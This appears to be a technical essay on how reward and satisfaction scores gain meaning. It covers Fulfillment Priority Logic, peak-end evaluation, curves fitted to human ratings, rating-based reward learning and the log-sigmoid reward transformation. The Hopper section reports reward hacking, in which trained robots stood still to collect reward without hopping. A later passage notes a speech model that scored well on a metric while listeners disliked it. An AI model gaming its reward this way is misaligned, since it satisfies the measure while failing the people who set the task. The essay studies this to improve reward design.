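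The accuracy implied by the logic's formal guarantee also depends on the scale. If the power mean of $n$ scores is $y$, no single score can be below $(n(y^p-1)+1)^{1/p}$. For two objectives with $p=-2$ and a power mean of 0.9, this minimum is 0.83. (The paper gives 0.38, which is the minimum for a power mean of 0.5.) The guarantee holds on both scales, but for the stopping robot, a score of at least 0.83 means stopping within about 0.43 m on the straight line and within about 0.22 m on the power curve that passes through people's anchors.

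### Three runs that score 0.90

FQ can misrepresent a run as a whole even if people agree with every step score. With $\gamma = 0.99$, three different runs all have an FQ of about 0.90: one where the robot fails completely for ten steps and is perfect from then on ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), one where it scores a steady 0.90, and one where it is perfect for 230 steps and then fails for good ($1 - 0.99^{230} \approx 0.90$).

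The table compares these runs over 1,000 steps. The last two columns use a simple form of the peak-end rule from psychology, according to which people judge an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its end. The most intense moment could be the worst or the best, so the table shows both.

| Run | FQ | Plain average | Worst moment and end | Best moment and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
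| Fails for 10 steps, then perfect | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Steady 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Perfect for 230 steps, then fails | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

FQ differs so much from the plain average because it gives half of its total weight to the first 69 steps, however long the run is. A ten-step failure at the start lowers FQ by 0.096, while the same failure 500 steps later lowers it by 0.0006. Training still takes late failures into account, because the algorithm also computes FQ from states in the middle of a run. When FQ is computed from step 500, the later failure lowers it by 0.096 too. But the value computed at the start is misleading if read as a rating of the whole run.

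If the stopping robot spends its first 100 steps more than 2 m from the mark, its FQ can't exceed $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, even if it then stops perfectly. People asked how well it stopped at the mark would give it 1. Redrawing the curve near the mark can't fix this, because the low score comes from the time the robot spent getting there.

### How people judge whole episodes

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a cold-water experiment that provides the best-known evidence that people don't judge an experience by simply adding up its moments. Participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most people still found painful. The second trial therefore involved more total pain. But according to the review in Strijbosch, Mitas and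 colleagues (2019), *From Experience to Memory*, a milder ending made people's memories of such episodes less negative.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues pooled 174 results on the peak-end rule in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022). The peak and end correlated 0.58 with people's later overall evaluations. The average of all moments did about as well, so these results don't show that people ignore the average. An episode's beginning had a weaker effect than its peak and end, and its duration had almost none. These results count against FQ's discounting more than against averaging, because discounting gives the beginning the most weight.

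The peak-end rule also fails in some settings. Strijbosch and colleagues showed 40 students a 14-minute virtual-reality film with pleasant and violent scenes, and the students' average feelings predicted their overall memory of it better than the peak and end did. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of whole days in three national samples, in which the duration-weighted average was the best predictor and people largely ignored the ending.

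All of these studies asked people about their own feelings, whereas a person rating a robot judges another's performance. *Evaluating Dynamic Performance* (Reb and Cropanzano, 2007) came closer to that situation by having 64 business students act as supervisors and rate salespeople from 26 weeks of sales figures. The instructions stressed that the rating concerned past performance only, and a separate question covered promotion. Average sales had the largest effect on the ratings, but students still rated improving records above deteriorating ones with the same average.

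People are therefore very unlikely to rate the three runs alike. The run that collapses after 230 steps has the lowest average, the worst ending and a downward trend, so it should come last on any of these accounts. It's harder to say whether people would prefer the run with the early failure or the steady 0.90. The robot that recovers has a higher plain average and an upward trend, but a frightening failure could dominate people's memory of the run.

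Researchers who learn rewards from people's judgements have noticed the same problem. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points out that the usual method assumes people judge every step separately and add the results without error, but viewers may remember later steps better or judge a robot by what it nearly did. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) instead assumes that a robot's perceived value rises to a peak and then falls until a person steps in to correct it.

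In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked people to rate robot behaviour on two tasks, but their method assumes that ratings follow a discounted return. Asking people to rate runs with equal returns but different endings could test this assumption.

### The hopping robot

The main behavioural evidence for the logic comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot trained to hop forwards. At each step, the benchmark's original reward gives 1 point for staying upright, adds the forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort. A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore earns about 1,000 points. El Mabsout and colleagues replaced this sum with a formula that requires every limb to move forwards and every joint to use little effort.

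They trained their algorithm with and without the logic for 48,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each version.

| Measure | With the logic | Without the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark reward | 2,289 | 750 |
| Fulfilment under the authors' formula | 0.625 | 0.194 |

The benchmark reward is the fairer measure, because the robots trained with the logic learned to maximise the fulfilment formula. Robots trained without the logic often learned to stand still and collect about 1,000 points. This is reward hacking, because they earned reward without hopping. Under the fulfilment formula, standing still scored only $3.8 \times 10^{-5}$.

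This is good evidence that the logic can prevent a particular failure, but it does so mainly through how it combines objectives. Suppose a robot that stands still scores 1 for effort, because it uses almost none, and 0 for speed. An ordinary average would give it 0.5, while the logic gives it 0 and would still do so if the speed score were squared. The result therefore depends on the bottom end of the speed scale and provides almost no evidence about the values in between. The formula also scores the speed of every limb, whereas the benchmark scores only overall forward speed, so some of the gain may come from measuring something different.

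Nobody asked people to rate the hopping, so a fulfilment of 0.625 might look excellent to a viewer, or barely acceptable. The experiment also covers only early training. The average of 750 without the logic is lower than the reward for standing still, so some of those robots hadn't learned to stay upright. The authors acknowledge that their algorithm reaches lower final performance than its competitors, although it learns faster at first. On Hopper it reached 2,000 points in 27,400 steps, compared with 66,600 for CrossQ, the fastest rival.

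The authors also list sensitivity to overestimated values as a limitation. The algorithm learns FQ with a neural network, whose estimates can be wrong even if the designer's scale is right. In a Hopper test that deliberately weakened one of the usual safeguards against unstable training, the average error reached 0.627 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correction based on observed returns cut it to about 0.14, but it adds another setting that the designer has to tune.

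### Breakpoints tuned for performance

*Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic* (Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues, 2026), a control-theory follow-up, gives its fulfilment curves in full. It presents a method for training controllers with a mathematical proof of stability. The proof needs a Lyapunov function, a measure of the system's distance from rest that must shrink at every step. Earlier methods ran a computationally demanding check of this condition throughout training. The new method first uses fulfilment scores to find a promising controller, then runs the exact check and repairs any violations.

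Average training time fell from almost 34 minutes to under 2 minutes for a pendulum, and from 4 minutes to 15 seconds for a vehicle following a circular path. A poor fulfilment scale can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because the final check is exact.

The follow-up also changes how scores combine over time. For the pendulum's angle and effort, it replaces the discounted average over time steps with a power mean at $p=-2$, which stays close to the lowest score. Even a brief failure therefore lowers the result sharply. If one step out of fifteen scores 0.01 and the others score 1, the plain average is 0.93 and the power mean is 0.04. But the power mean ignores the order of the steps, so a run that improves and one that deteriorates get the same result if their step scores are the same.

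The curves, which the authors say they "minimally hand-tuned to obtain the best performance", are straight lines between breakpoints. For the pendulum's angle, the input is 1 when the pendulum is upright and 0 when it hangs straight down. Fulfilment rises from 0.01 at an input of 0.6 to 0.9 at an input of 0.7. If the input changes linearly with the angle, those inputs correspond to 72° and 54° from upright.

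The score is this generous because training runs start away from upright and last at most 15 steps, so even a good controller spends much of a run tilted. The faster training is evidence that the breakpoints work well for this kind of training. But someone who saw a pendulum leaning at 54° would probably not call it 90 per cent upright.

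## Curves fitted to human ratings

People can say whether a pendulum leaning at 54° is 90 per cent upright. On the second view of where a satisfaction score gets its meaning, designers should collect such answers and fit the score to them.

Fitting the curve to ratings makes sense if the score should match how well people think an outcome met the objective, because a designer's curve is only a guess at something that anyone can measure. Three reasonable curves through the same half-metre anchor gave the 1 m stop scores of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.25, and nothing in the formulas shows which is right. The right score is the average rating of a 1 m stop, because that number has the smallest expected squared difference from a randomly chosen person's rating. An average also comes with a margin of error. People can also rate things that have no obvious measurement, such as the helpfulness of an answer,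 where a designer would have no quantity to base a curve on.

### Rating sample outcomes

The simplest method is direct rating. The designer picks outcomes that cover the whole range, shows them to people in random order, and asks for a rating of each on a fixed scale. A computer then finds the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the average ratings. The designer can leave a few outcomes out of the fit to test whether the curve predicts their ratings.

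Suppose 25 people rate the robot's 1 m stop from 0 to 10, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Dividing by 10 gives a score of 0.2 with a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{25} = 0.04$, so the 95 per cent margin is about 0.08. This rules out the squared exponential, which gives 0.06, but not the other two curves. With 100 raters the margin shrinks to about 0.04, and none of the three curves fits.

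Direct rating assumes that going from 2 to 4 on the scale means as much to people as going from 6 to 8. Bisection avoids this assumption by having people judge differences.

### Bisection for the stopping robot

In bisection, a person names the outcome that lies halfway in value between two others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa describe the method in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). For the robot, the endpoints are already fixed at $s(0.1)=1$ and $s(2)=0$, and the person answers three questions to set points between them.

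1. Which stop makes the improvement from 2 m to that stop as large as the improvement from that stop to 0.1 m? The person says 0.5 m, so $s(0.5)=0.5$.
2. Which stop is halfway in value between 2 m and 0.5 m? The person says 0.9 m, so $s(0.9)=0.25$.
3. Which stop is halfway in value between 0.5 m and 0.1 m? The person says 0.3 m, so $s(0.3)=0.75$.

Before the first question, two correctly ordered curves could differ by as much as 1 between neighbouring anchors. Now they can differ by at most 0.25 between any two neighbouring anchors. Four more questions, one for each remaining gap, would reduce this to 0.125. Joining the current anchors with straight lines gives the 1 m stop a score of 0.23, close to the 0.2 from direct rating.

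The answers also allow a consistency check. The stops at 0.9 m and 0.3 m score 0.25 and 0.75, so the person should again choose 0.5 m as the stop halfway in value between them. If the person says 0.55 m, which scores 0.47 on the joined-up curve, the inconsistency is only 0.03. An answer of 0.7 m, which scores 0.375, would be a reason to start over. The check matters because a careless first answer also spoils the two questions that build on it, whereas a careless direct rating affects only that rating.

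Some people find "halfway in value" too abstract, so Keeney and Raiffa ask how much of something else, such as energy, a person would give up for an improvement. A stop is halfway if the person would accept as much extra energy use to improve from 2 m to that stop as from that stop to 0.1 m. This works only if the answer doesn't depend on how much energy the robot already uses.

James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin showed in 1979 when such answers define what they call a measurable value function. People must be able to rank differences between outcomes, and those rankings must be consistent. For example, if each of two successive improvements is at least as large as its counterpart elsewhere on the scale, the two together must be at least as large as their counterparts together. The scores then form an interval scale in Stevens's sense. Dyer and Sarin distinguish this function from the one that describes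 a person's choices between gambles, so someone who fears the two-metre skid can still put the half-metre stop at 0.5.

### Ordinal regression

Many rating forms offer only a few words, such as "bad", "OK" and "good". Averaging them requires numbers, and the usual choice of 0, 0.5 and 1 assumes that "OK" is exactly halfway. Ordinal regression estimates the spacing instead. It assumes that each outcome has a hidden score $z$, that each rater perceives it with some random error, and that the grade depends on where the perceived score falls among a set of cutpoints. In the common logistic version,

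$$P(\text{grade } j \text{ or lower}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(c_j - z))},$$

where $c_j$ is the cutpoint just above grade $j$. A computer looks for the hidden scores and cutpoints that make the observed grades most probable.

Suppose 100 people grade each of four stops. Only differences between hidden scores matter, so we can set the half-metre stop's score to 0. Cutpoints at −1.39 and 1.39 then reproduce all the counts in the table.

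| Stop | Bad | OK | Good | Hidden score | Hidden score, rescaled | Average grade, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1 | 9 | 90 | 3.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 m | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 1 m | 60 | 36 | 4 | −1.79 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 2 m | 95 | 5 | 0 | −4.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last two columns come from the same 400 grades but place the 1 m stop differently. The average grade puts it close to the 2 m stop because most people call both bad. The hidden score puts them further apart because 60 "bad" grades and 95 "bad" grades imply very different positions relative to the cutpoint. Ordinal regression replaces the assumption that "OK" is halfway with the assumption that raters' errors follow the same logistic distribution for every stop. A designer who wants the score to match average ratings should use the average grade that the model predicts, with the hidden score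 only as an intermediate step in calculating it.

### Speech quality, the mature case

Telephone engineers have fitted curves to ratings for decades. Listeners grade a speech sample from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is its mean opinion score. Because listening tests are slow, engineers also use PESQ, an algorithm that compares the received speech with the original recording. Its raw scores run from −0.5 to 4.5 and don't match listeners' grades.

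The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) published a conversion in its recommendation P.862.1, ITU's *Mapping function for transforming P.862 raw result scores to MOS-LQO* (2003). For a raw score $x$, the predicted opinion score is

$$y = 0.999 + \frac{4}{1+\exp(-1.4945x+4.6607)}.$$

A raw score of 2 gives 1.63, and a raw score of 3.5 gives 3.55. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 using $(y-1)/4$, these are 0.16 and 0.64. Without the fit, a designer might have mapped the raw range evenly onto 0 to 1, giving 0.5 and 0.8. Speech that listeners rate close to "bad" would then count as half satisfactory. A straight line is right only if equal steps in the measurement are equal steps in perceived quality. *Survey on QoE\QoS Correlation Models For Multimedia Services* (2013) notes that they rarely are, and that curved mappings usually correlate better with people's ratings.

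The ITU fitted its single curve to a large body of listener data from different applications and languages (ITU, 2003). Ericsson's patent *Mapping objective voice quality metrics to a MOS domain for field measurements* describes a similar fit for mobile networks in much more detail. Ericsson collected 1,052 speech samples from the networks of 14 providers in the United States and Europe by driving around with test equipment. It planned the routes so that the samples covered the quality range evenly in steps of half a point, although some networks couldn't supply the best or worst speech. Forty-four listeners graded each sample.

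Because the grading took four separate listening tests, each test included the same reference samples, and Ericsson used them to bring the four sets of grades onto one scale. These samples work like the robot's anchors. The fitted curve was

$$y = 1 + \frac{4}{1+\exp(-1.7244x+5.0187)}.$$

| Raw score | ITU curve | Ericsson curve | ITU, from 0 to 1 | Ericsson, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
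| 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The two curves take the same input and have the same shape, but they differ by 0.39 points at a raw score of 3.5. A fitted curve therefore depends on the kinds of speech and listeners used to fit it, and applying it to other conditions assumes that it still holds there.

Ericsson checked its fit by comparing predicted and actual opinion scores. The prediction was within half a point for 94.5 per cent of samples, against 83.5 per cent for the raw scores. The patent describes fitting the curve to the whole database and reports errors on the same samples, but with only two coefficients and more than a thousand samples, this probably overstates the accuracy very little. The results were weaker when broken down by network and direction of transmission. In some groups the correlation with listeners' scores fell after the conversion. Prediction error improved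 by a statistically significant amount in only 4.8 per cent of groups, partly because many had too few samples for a test.

The patent also overstates the precision of an average from 44 listeners. It gives a 95 per cent margin of ±0.109 points, but with a standard deviation of 0.723, that is only one standard error ($0.723/\sqrt{44}$). The correct margin is about ±0.21 points, or ±0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still far smaller than the gap of 0.25 between neighbouring grades.

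Later versions of PESQ show how measurement errors can undermine a good fit. The ITU added a version for a wider range of sound frequencies, and *Navigating PESQ* (2025) found that its scores differed from the older raw scores by as much as 1.86 points. A correction to ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* then showed that the wider version predicted opinion scores 0.8 points too low on average, equivalent to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it passed the audio to its loudness model at the wrong level. The ITU withdrew the whole PESQ family in January 2024 in favour of a newer standard, although researchers still use PESQ widely. High predicted quality also stops being good evidence once a system trains on it. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026) cites a model that scored well on PESQ while listeners rated it very poorly.

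### Learning a reward from ratings

A speech engineer with one measurement needs only a curve with two coefficients, but someone who wants a simulated robot to do a backflip has no such measurement, so the ratings have to train a whole reward model. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method in which a person watches one short clip at a time and gives it one of $n$ grades, from 0 for the worst to $n-1$ for the best.

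The reward model assigns a reward to every step of the clip, and the discounted sum is the clip's predicted return $\hat R$. The method then rescales the return using the lowest and highest predicted returns among all the rated clips:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\hat R - \hat R_{\min}}{\hat R_{\max} - \hat R_{\min}}$$

$\tilde R$ lies between 0 and 1, but the best clip gets 1 even if every clip is terrible, so it isn't a satisfaction score. The method uses the person's ratings to set boundaries $B_0 = 0 \le B_1 \le \dots \le B_n = 1$, which divide the range into grades so that each grade contains as many clips as the person assigned to it.

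Suppose a person grades ten clips of the stopping robot and calls five bad, three OK and two good. The rescaled returns, in order, are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.36, 0.44, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The boundary between bad and OK is midway between the fifth and sixth returns, at 0.4, and the one between OK and good is midway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.7. These boundaries match only the number of clips in each grade, so the five clips below 0.4 may not be the five that the person called bad. Training has to change the returns so that the two groups match.

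For that, the model needs a probability for each grade:

$$Q(i) = \frac{\exp\big(-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \exp\big(-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})\big)}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only for the grade whose boundaries enclose $\tilde R$, so that grade gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the probability falls outside the boundaries. For the clip at 0.5, with $k=30$, the probabilities are 11 per cent for bad, 87 per cent for OK and 2 per cent for good.

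The loss for a clip is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual grade. It is 0.14 if the person called this clip OK and 3.74 if they called it good. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total over all clips:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{clips}} \log Q(\text{grade the person gave})$$

This method is close to ordinal regression, with the predicted return as the hidden score, but it sets the cutpoints from the rating counts instead of fitting them. If the clips come mostly from an early, clumsy robot, the cutpoints reflect that mix. To get a score that people could read as a degree of success, a designer would have to convert the probabilities into an expected grade. With bad, OK and good graded 0, 0.5 and 1, the clip with a predicted return of 0.5 gets an expected grade of 0.46.

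### Effort and frustration

White and colleagues tested their method on 20 people who had no experience with the simulated robots. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. Participants found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, and felt more successful when rating. They gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons.

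People got through more clips a minute when comparing (about 17) than when rating, because each comparison involves two clips. But the number of judgements matters for training, not the number of clips. A choice between two grades and a comparison each carry at most one bit of information, so raters could supply up to 60 per cent more information in the same time than people comparing clips.

The study used only two grades, so it didn't test whether people would find seven grades as easy. Participants liked the two methods equally well, despite their other answers. The robots trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The advantage was clearest among the three best participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because those participants were selected by their results. One participant's ratings for a running robot led to a final reward below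 −10, while most runs ended above 20.

### Tuning the method

Rating-based learning has more settings than learning from comparisons. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried eight kinds of adjustment using simulated raters, which grade clips by the task's true reward. One adjustment, changing a function inside the reward model's neural network, raised the running robot's reward from 130 to almost 300 when the raters used two grades.

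For the original probability formula, $k=1$ gave the best average in four of six combinations of robot and number of grades. But at $k=1$, every grade has a probability between 31 and 36 per cent for the clip at 0.5 in the ten-clip example. Real raters are surely not that erratic, so the best $k$ for training is a poor estimate of how much raters disagree. The squared scores in Fulfillment Priority Logic were also chosen because they train well, and they don't describe people accurately either.

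Rose and colleagues also tried a formula based on the distance from the middle of each grade's range. It gave steadier results when they changed how strict the simulated rater was, but it can contradict the boundaries when grades differ in width. With boundaries at 0.4 and 0.7, a clip at 0.39 falls within "bad", but it is nearer to the middle of "OK" (0.55) than to the middle of "bad" (0.2), so the formula makes "OK" more likely.

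In the tests of strictness, the same method trained better or worse robots depending on where the simulated rater drew the line between grades. Rose and colleagues picked the best settings by looking at the true reward. A real project couldn't do this, because people collect ratings when they don't have a true reward. The researchers call the paper a work in progress.

Two other papers extend the method. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the rated clips when training the policy, on the principle that a good policy should stay further from behaviour with low ratings. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats each rating as both a category and a number, and learns how to weight the two. Across six simulated tasks with ten runs each, learning the weights led to higher task reward than fixing them in advance. This suggests that ratings hold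 some information about spacing as well as order, but higher task reward is only indirect evidence.

### Keeping the order and dropping the boundaries

Kharyal and colleagues object that White's method pulls every clip in a grade towards the middle of that grade's range. Two "good" clips may differ a lot, and a reward function that reflects this accurately can have a higher loss than one that doesn't. Their method, R4, uses no boundaries. It takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade.

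Suppose three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0, but the model's returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$, and it drops to 0 when the ranks match the grades. Smoothing the ranking lets the model learn from small changes in the returns.

The paper proves that, with error-free ratings and exact ranks, the loss is lowest for precisely the reward functions that rank every higher-graded clip above every lower-graded one. Kharyal and colleagues present this as a strength because it never excludes the true reward. It is also a serious limit for a satisfaction function, because the loss depends only on order. The stopping robot's score and its square would both have a loss of 0, but they lead to different choices between the safe stop and the gamble. A designer could restore the spacing between scores afterwards by fitting an increasing curve from predicted return to average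 rating.

R4 worked well for training robots. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, clips of a hopping robot, or both. The researchers trained reward models with each method, using 100 ratings per person per task.

| Task | People | R4 | White's method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm (closer to 0 is better) | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopping robot (higher is better) | 6 | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

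These are final rewards on the standard benchmark, which neither method used in training. The result with real people is more convincing than the simulated tests of the same comparison, which had only five runs per task. The paper reports p-values below 0.03 for a gain in learning speed or final reward on every simulated task, but it gives 0.040 and 0.053 for the reaching arm.

R4 was also less affected by careless ratings. On a simulated balancing task, it lost no more performance when 80 per cent of the ratings were moved up or down by one grade than White's method did when 10 per cent were.

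### How many grades to offer

People can't express differences they notice if a scale has too few grades, and they have trouble using the grades consistently if it has too many. The evidence on how many grades work best comes mostly from small experiments.

| Source | Who gave the grades | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues, running robot | one of the authors, three runs per setting | 3 to 7 grades worked better than 2 or 8 |
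| White and colleagues, two-legged walker | simulated rater, ten runs | more grades helped, and 5 or 6 beat comparisons |
| White and colleagues, four-legged robot | simulated rater, ten runs | more grades hurt, but 2 or 3 beat comparisons |
| Kharyal and colleagues, two tasks | eight people who chose their own scales | people used 4 to 12 grades, and just over six on average |
| Kharyal and colleagues, reaching arm | simulated rater | the number mattered for White's method but hardly for R4 |

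Human confusion can't explain the simulated results, because a simulated rater never forgets what grade 7 means. White and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced boundaries caused the drop for the four-legged robot. Rose and colleagues point to uneven data, since ratings usually come early in training, when a random policy fills some grades and leaves others nearly empty. Both explanations concern the learning method more than the raters, and R4's stability is consistent with this.

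Five to seven grades is a reasonable default. It falls within the range that worked for the one human rater tested at every setting, and it is close to what people chose for themselves. The exact number matters less when many people rate each outcome. A single rater with five grades can't give a score between 0.5 and 0.75, but the average of 44 listeners can fall there. The number matters more when each clip gets one rating from one person, as in the robot studies.

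### When the curve copies the raters

A score fitted to human ratings reproduces the raters' habits. If raters avoid the top grade, even a perfect outcome will score below 1, and if they grow stricter as the robot improves, the score will become stricter too. White and colleagues warn that attention and fatigue may make ratings inconsistent. Context and personal differences also affect ratings.

Shared anchors remove some of the differences between raters. Suppose a lenient rater gives the 2 m, 0.5 m and 0.1 m stops 4, 7 and 10 out of 10, while a strict rater gives them 0, 4 and 8. If we rescale each person's ratings so that the 2 m stop gets 0 and the 0.1 m stop gets 1, both ratings of the half-metre stop become 0.5. Ericsson's reference samples served the same purpose in its four listening tests. Without such anchors, raw ratings from different people may not be comparable. Kharyal and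 colleagues caution about this in their own data, in which each person invented a scale.

Rescaling assumes that both raters are equally happy with the 0.1 m stop. If the strict rater is less satisfied with it, the anchors remove a real difference, just as rescaling each prompt separately did for Whitfill and Slocum's language models.

Pooling raters averages out habits that vary from person to person. Kharyal and colleagues show that the squared error in R4 leads the model to fit the average rating, so random mistakes do no lasting harm unless they are skewed enough to give a worse clip a higher average than a better one. The spacing between ratings is easier to distort than their order. If most raters gave the three stops 0, 7 and 10 because they dislike middling grades, the order would be right and the anchors would change nothing. The fitted curve would put the half-metre stop at about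 0.7, and recruiting another thousand people with the same habit would narrow the margin of error without correcting that value.

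## Scores derived from comparisons with a good-enough response

A person who avoids middling grades can still say which of two answers is better. Some researchers therefore collect comparisons instead of ratings. They choose a good-enough reference response and define the satisfaction score as the probability that people would prefer an output to that reference. An output exactly as good as the reference scores 0.5.

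### The case for comparing

Raters don't need a shared scale to compare responses. The lenient rater and the strict rater gave the half-metre stop 7 and 4 out of 10, but both put it above the two-metre stop, so their comparisons agree. People may also be better at comparing than at scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found in seven tasks that people who compared items made fewer ordering errors and finished sooner than people who gave each item a number. However, White and colleagues' participants found comparing robot clips slower and more demanding than rating them.

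Researchers can also test this score by asking 100 people to compare the answer with the reference. If the score is 0.8, about 80 of them should prefer the answer. A helpfulness score of 0.8 from a designer's curve doesn't give such a specific prediction.

Finally, a reference gives the score a fixed point on every prompt. A score of 0.5 means the same thing for a tax question and a poem only if their reference responses are equally good, so the choice of reference matters.

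### From choices to a reward

Nobody can ask 100 people about every answer that a language model produces during training, so a reward model predicts their choices. Developers usually build one by taking a trained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). The network reads the prompt and the answer, but the standard method uses only its output at the end of the answer and discards all earlier ones, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes.

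The Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. As in rating-based learning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the chosen answer has a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1, the model gives the actual choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

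The logistic function comes from assuming that people perceive each answer's hidden reward with random noise, as in ordinal regression, and pick whichever answer seems better at that moment. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic.

Solving the formula for the difference in reward gives $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds of winning. A difference of 0 means an even chance of winning, 2.2 means 90 per cent, 4.6 means 99 per cent and 6.9 means 99.9 per cent. No finite difference means certainty, so raw reward has no upper limit. If people always choose the same answer of a pair, widening the difference always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Raw reward also has no fixed zero, because only differences affect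 the loss. Subtracting the reward of a reference response sets a zero point, and applying the sigmoid to the result keeps the score between 0 and 1.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid transformation

Training could use the probability of beating the reference in several ways. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives one from the aim that the trained model should produce the same answers as the starting model, but only the good ones.

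Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of its good answers is

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\;p(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{p(\text{good}\mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every answer to a prompt. So to get the target distribution, training has to multiply each answer's starting probability by its chance of being good, then rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1.

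Standard training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(x,y)] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $u$ is the reward used in training, the KL divergence measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. A known result gives the best possible policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\kappa\big)$$

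With $\kappa = 1$, this policy matches the target if $\exp(u) = p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, so the right reward is $u = \log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. (Any other $\kappa$ raises the chance of being good to the power $1/\kappa$, so a smaller $\kappa$ makes the model more selective.)

It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model that has a probability of $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's reward, and so

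$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

If people had instead labelled single answers as good or bad, the reward model could learn $p(\text{good})$ directly, and no reference would be necessary.

An invented example with three possible answers and $\kappa = 1$ shows what the transformation changes.

| Answer | Starting probability | Chance of beating the reference | Probability after training on raw reward | Probability after training on log-sigmoid |
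|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The log-sigmoid reward multiplies each starting probability by the chance of winning (0.2, 0.5 and 0.9). The raw reward multiplies it by the odds of winning (0.25, 1 and 9), which strongly favours answer C.

The difference is largest when an answer is almost certain to beat the reference. In Wang and colleagues' example, one answer has a 0.99 chance of beating the reference and another has a 0.999 chance. Their odds of winning are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so training on raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. After the transformation, the factor is $0.999/0.99 \approx 1.01$. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between these two answers, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward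 model can reliably detect it.

Both factors assume $\kappa = 1$. Weakening the penalty to $\kappa = 0.1$ raises each factor to the tenth power, which gives about ten billion for raw reward and 1.09 for the log-sigmoid.

### Choosing the reference response

Well below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so if the reference is too good for the model to reach, training proceeds much as it would on raw reward. Above the reference the curve flattens quickly, so if the reference is too poor, the model gains little reward by improving beyond a poor answer. Wang and colleagues recommend using a good answer that the model can achieve, in a range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful.

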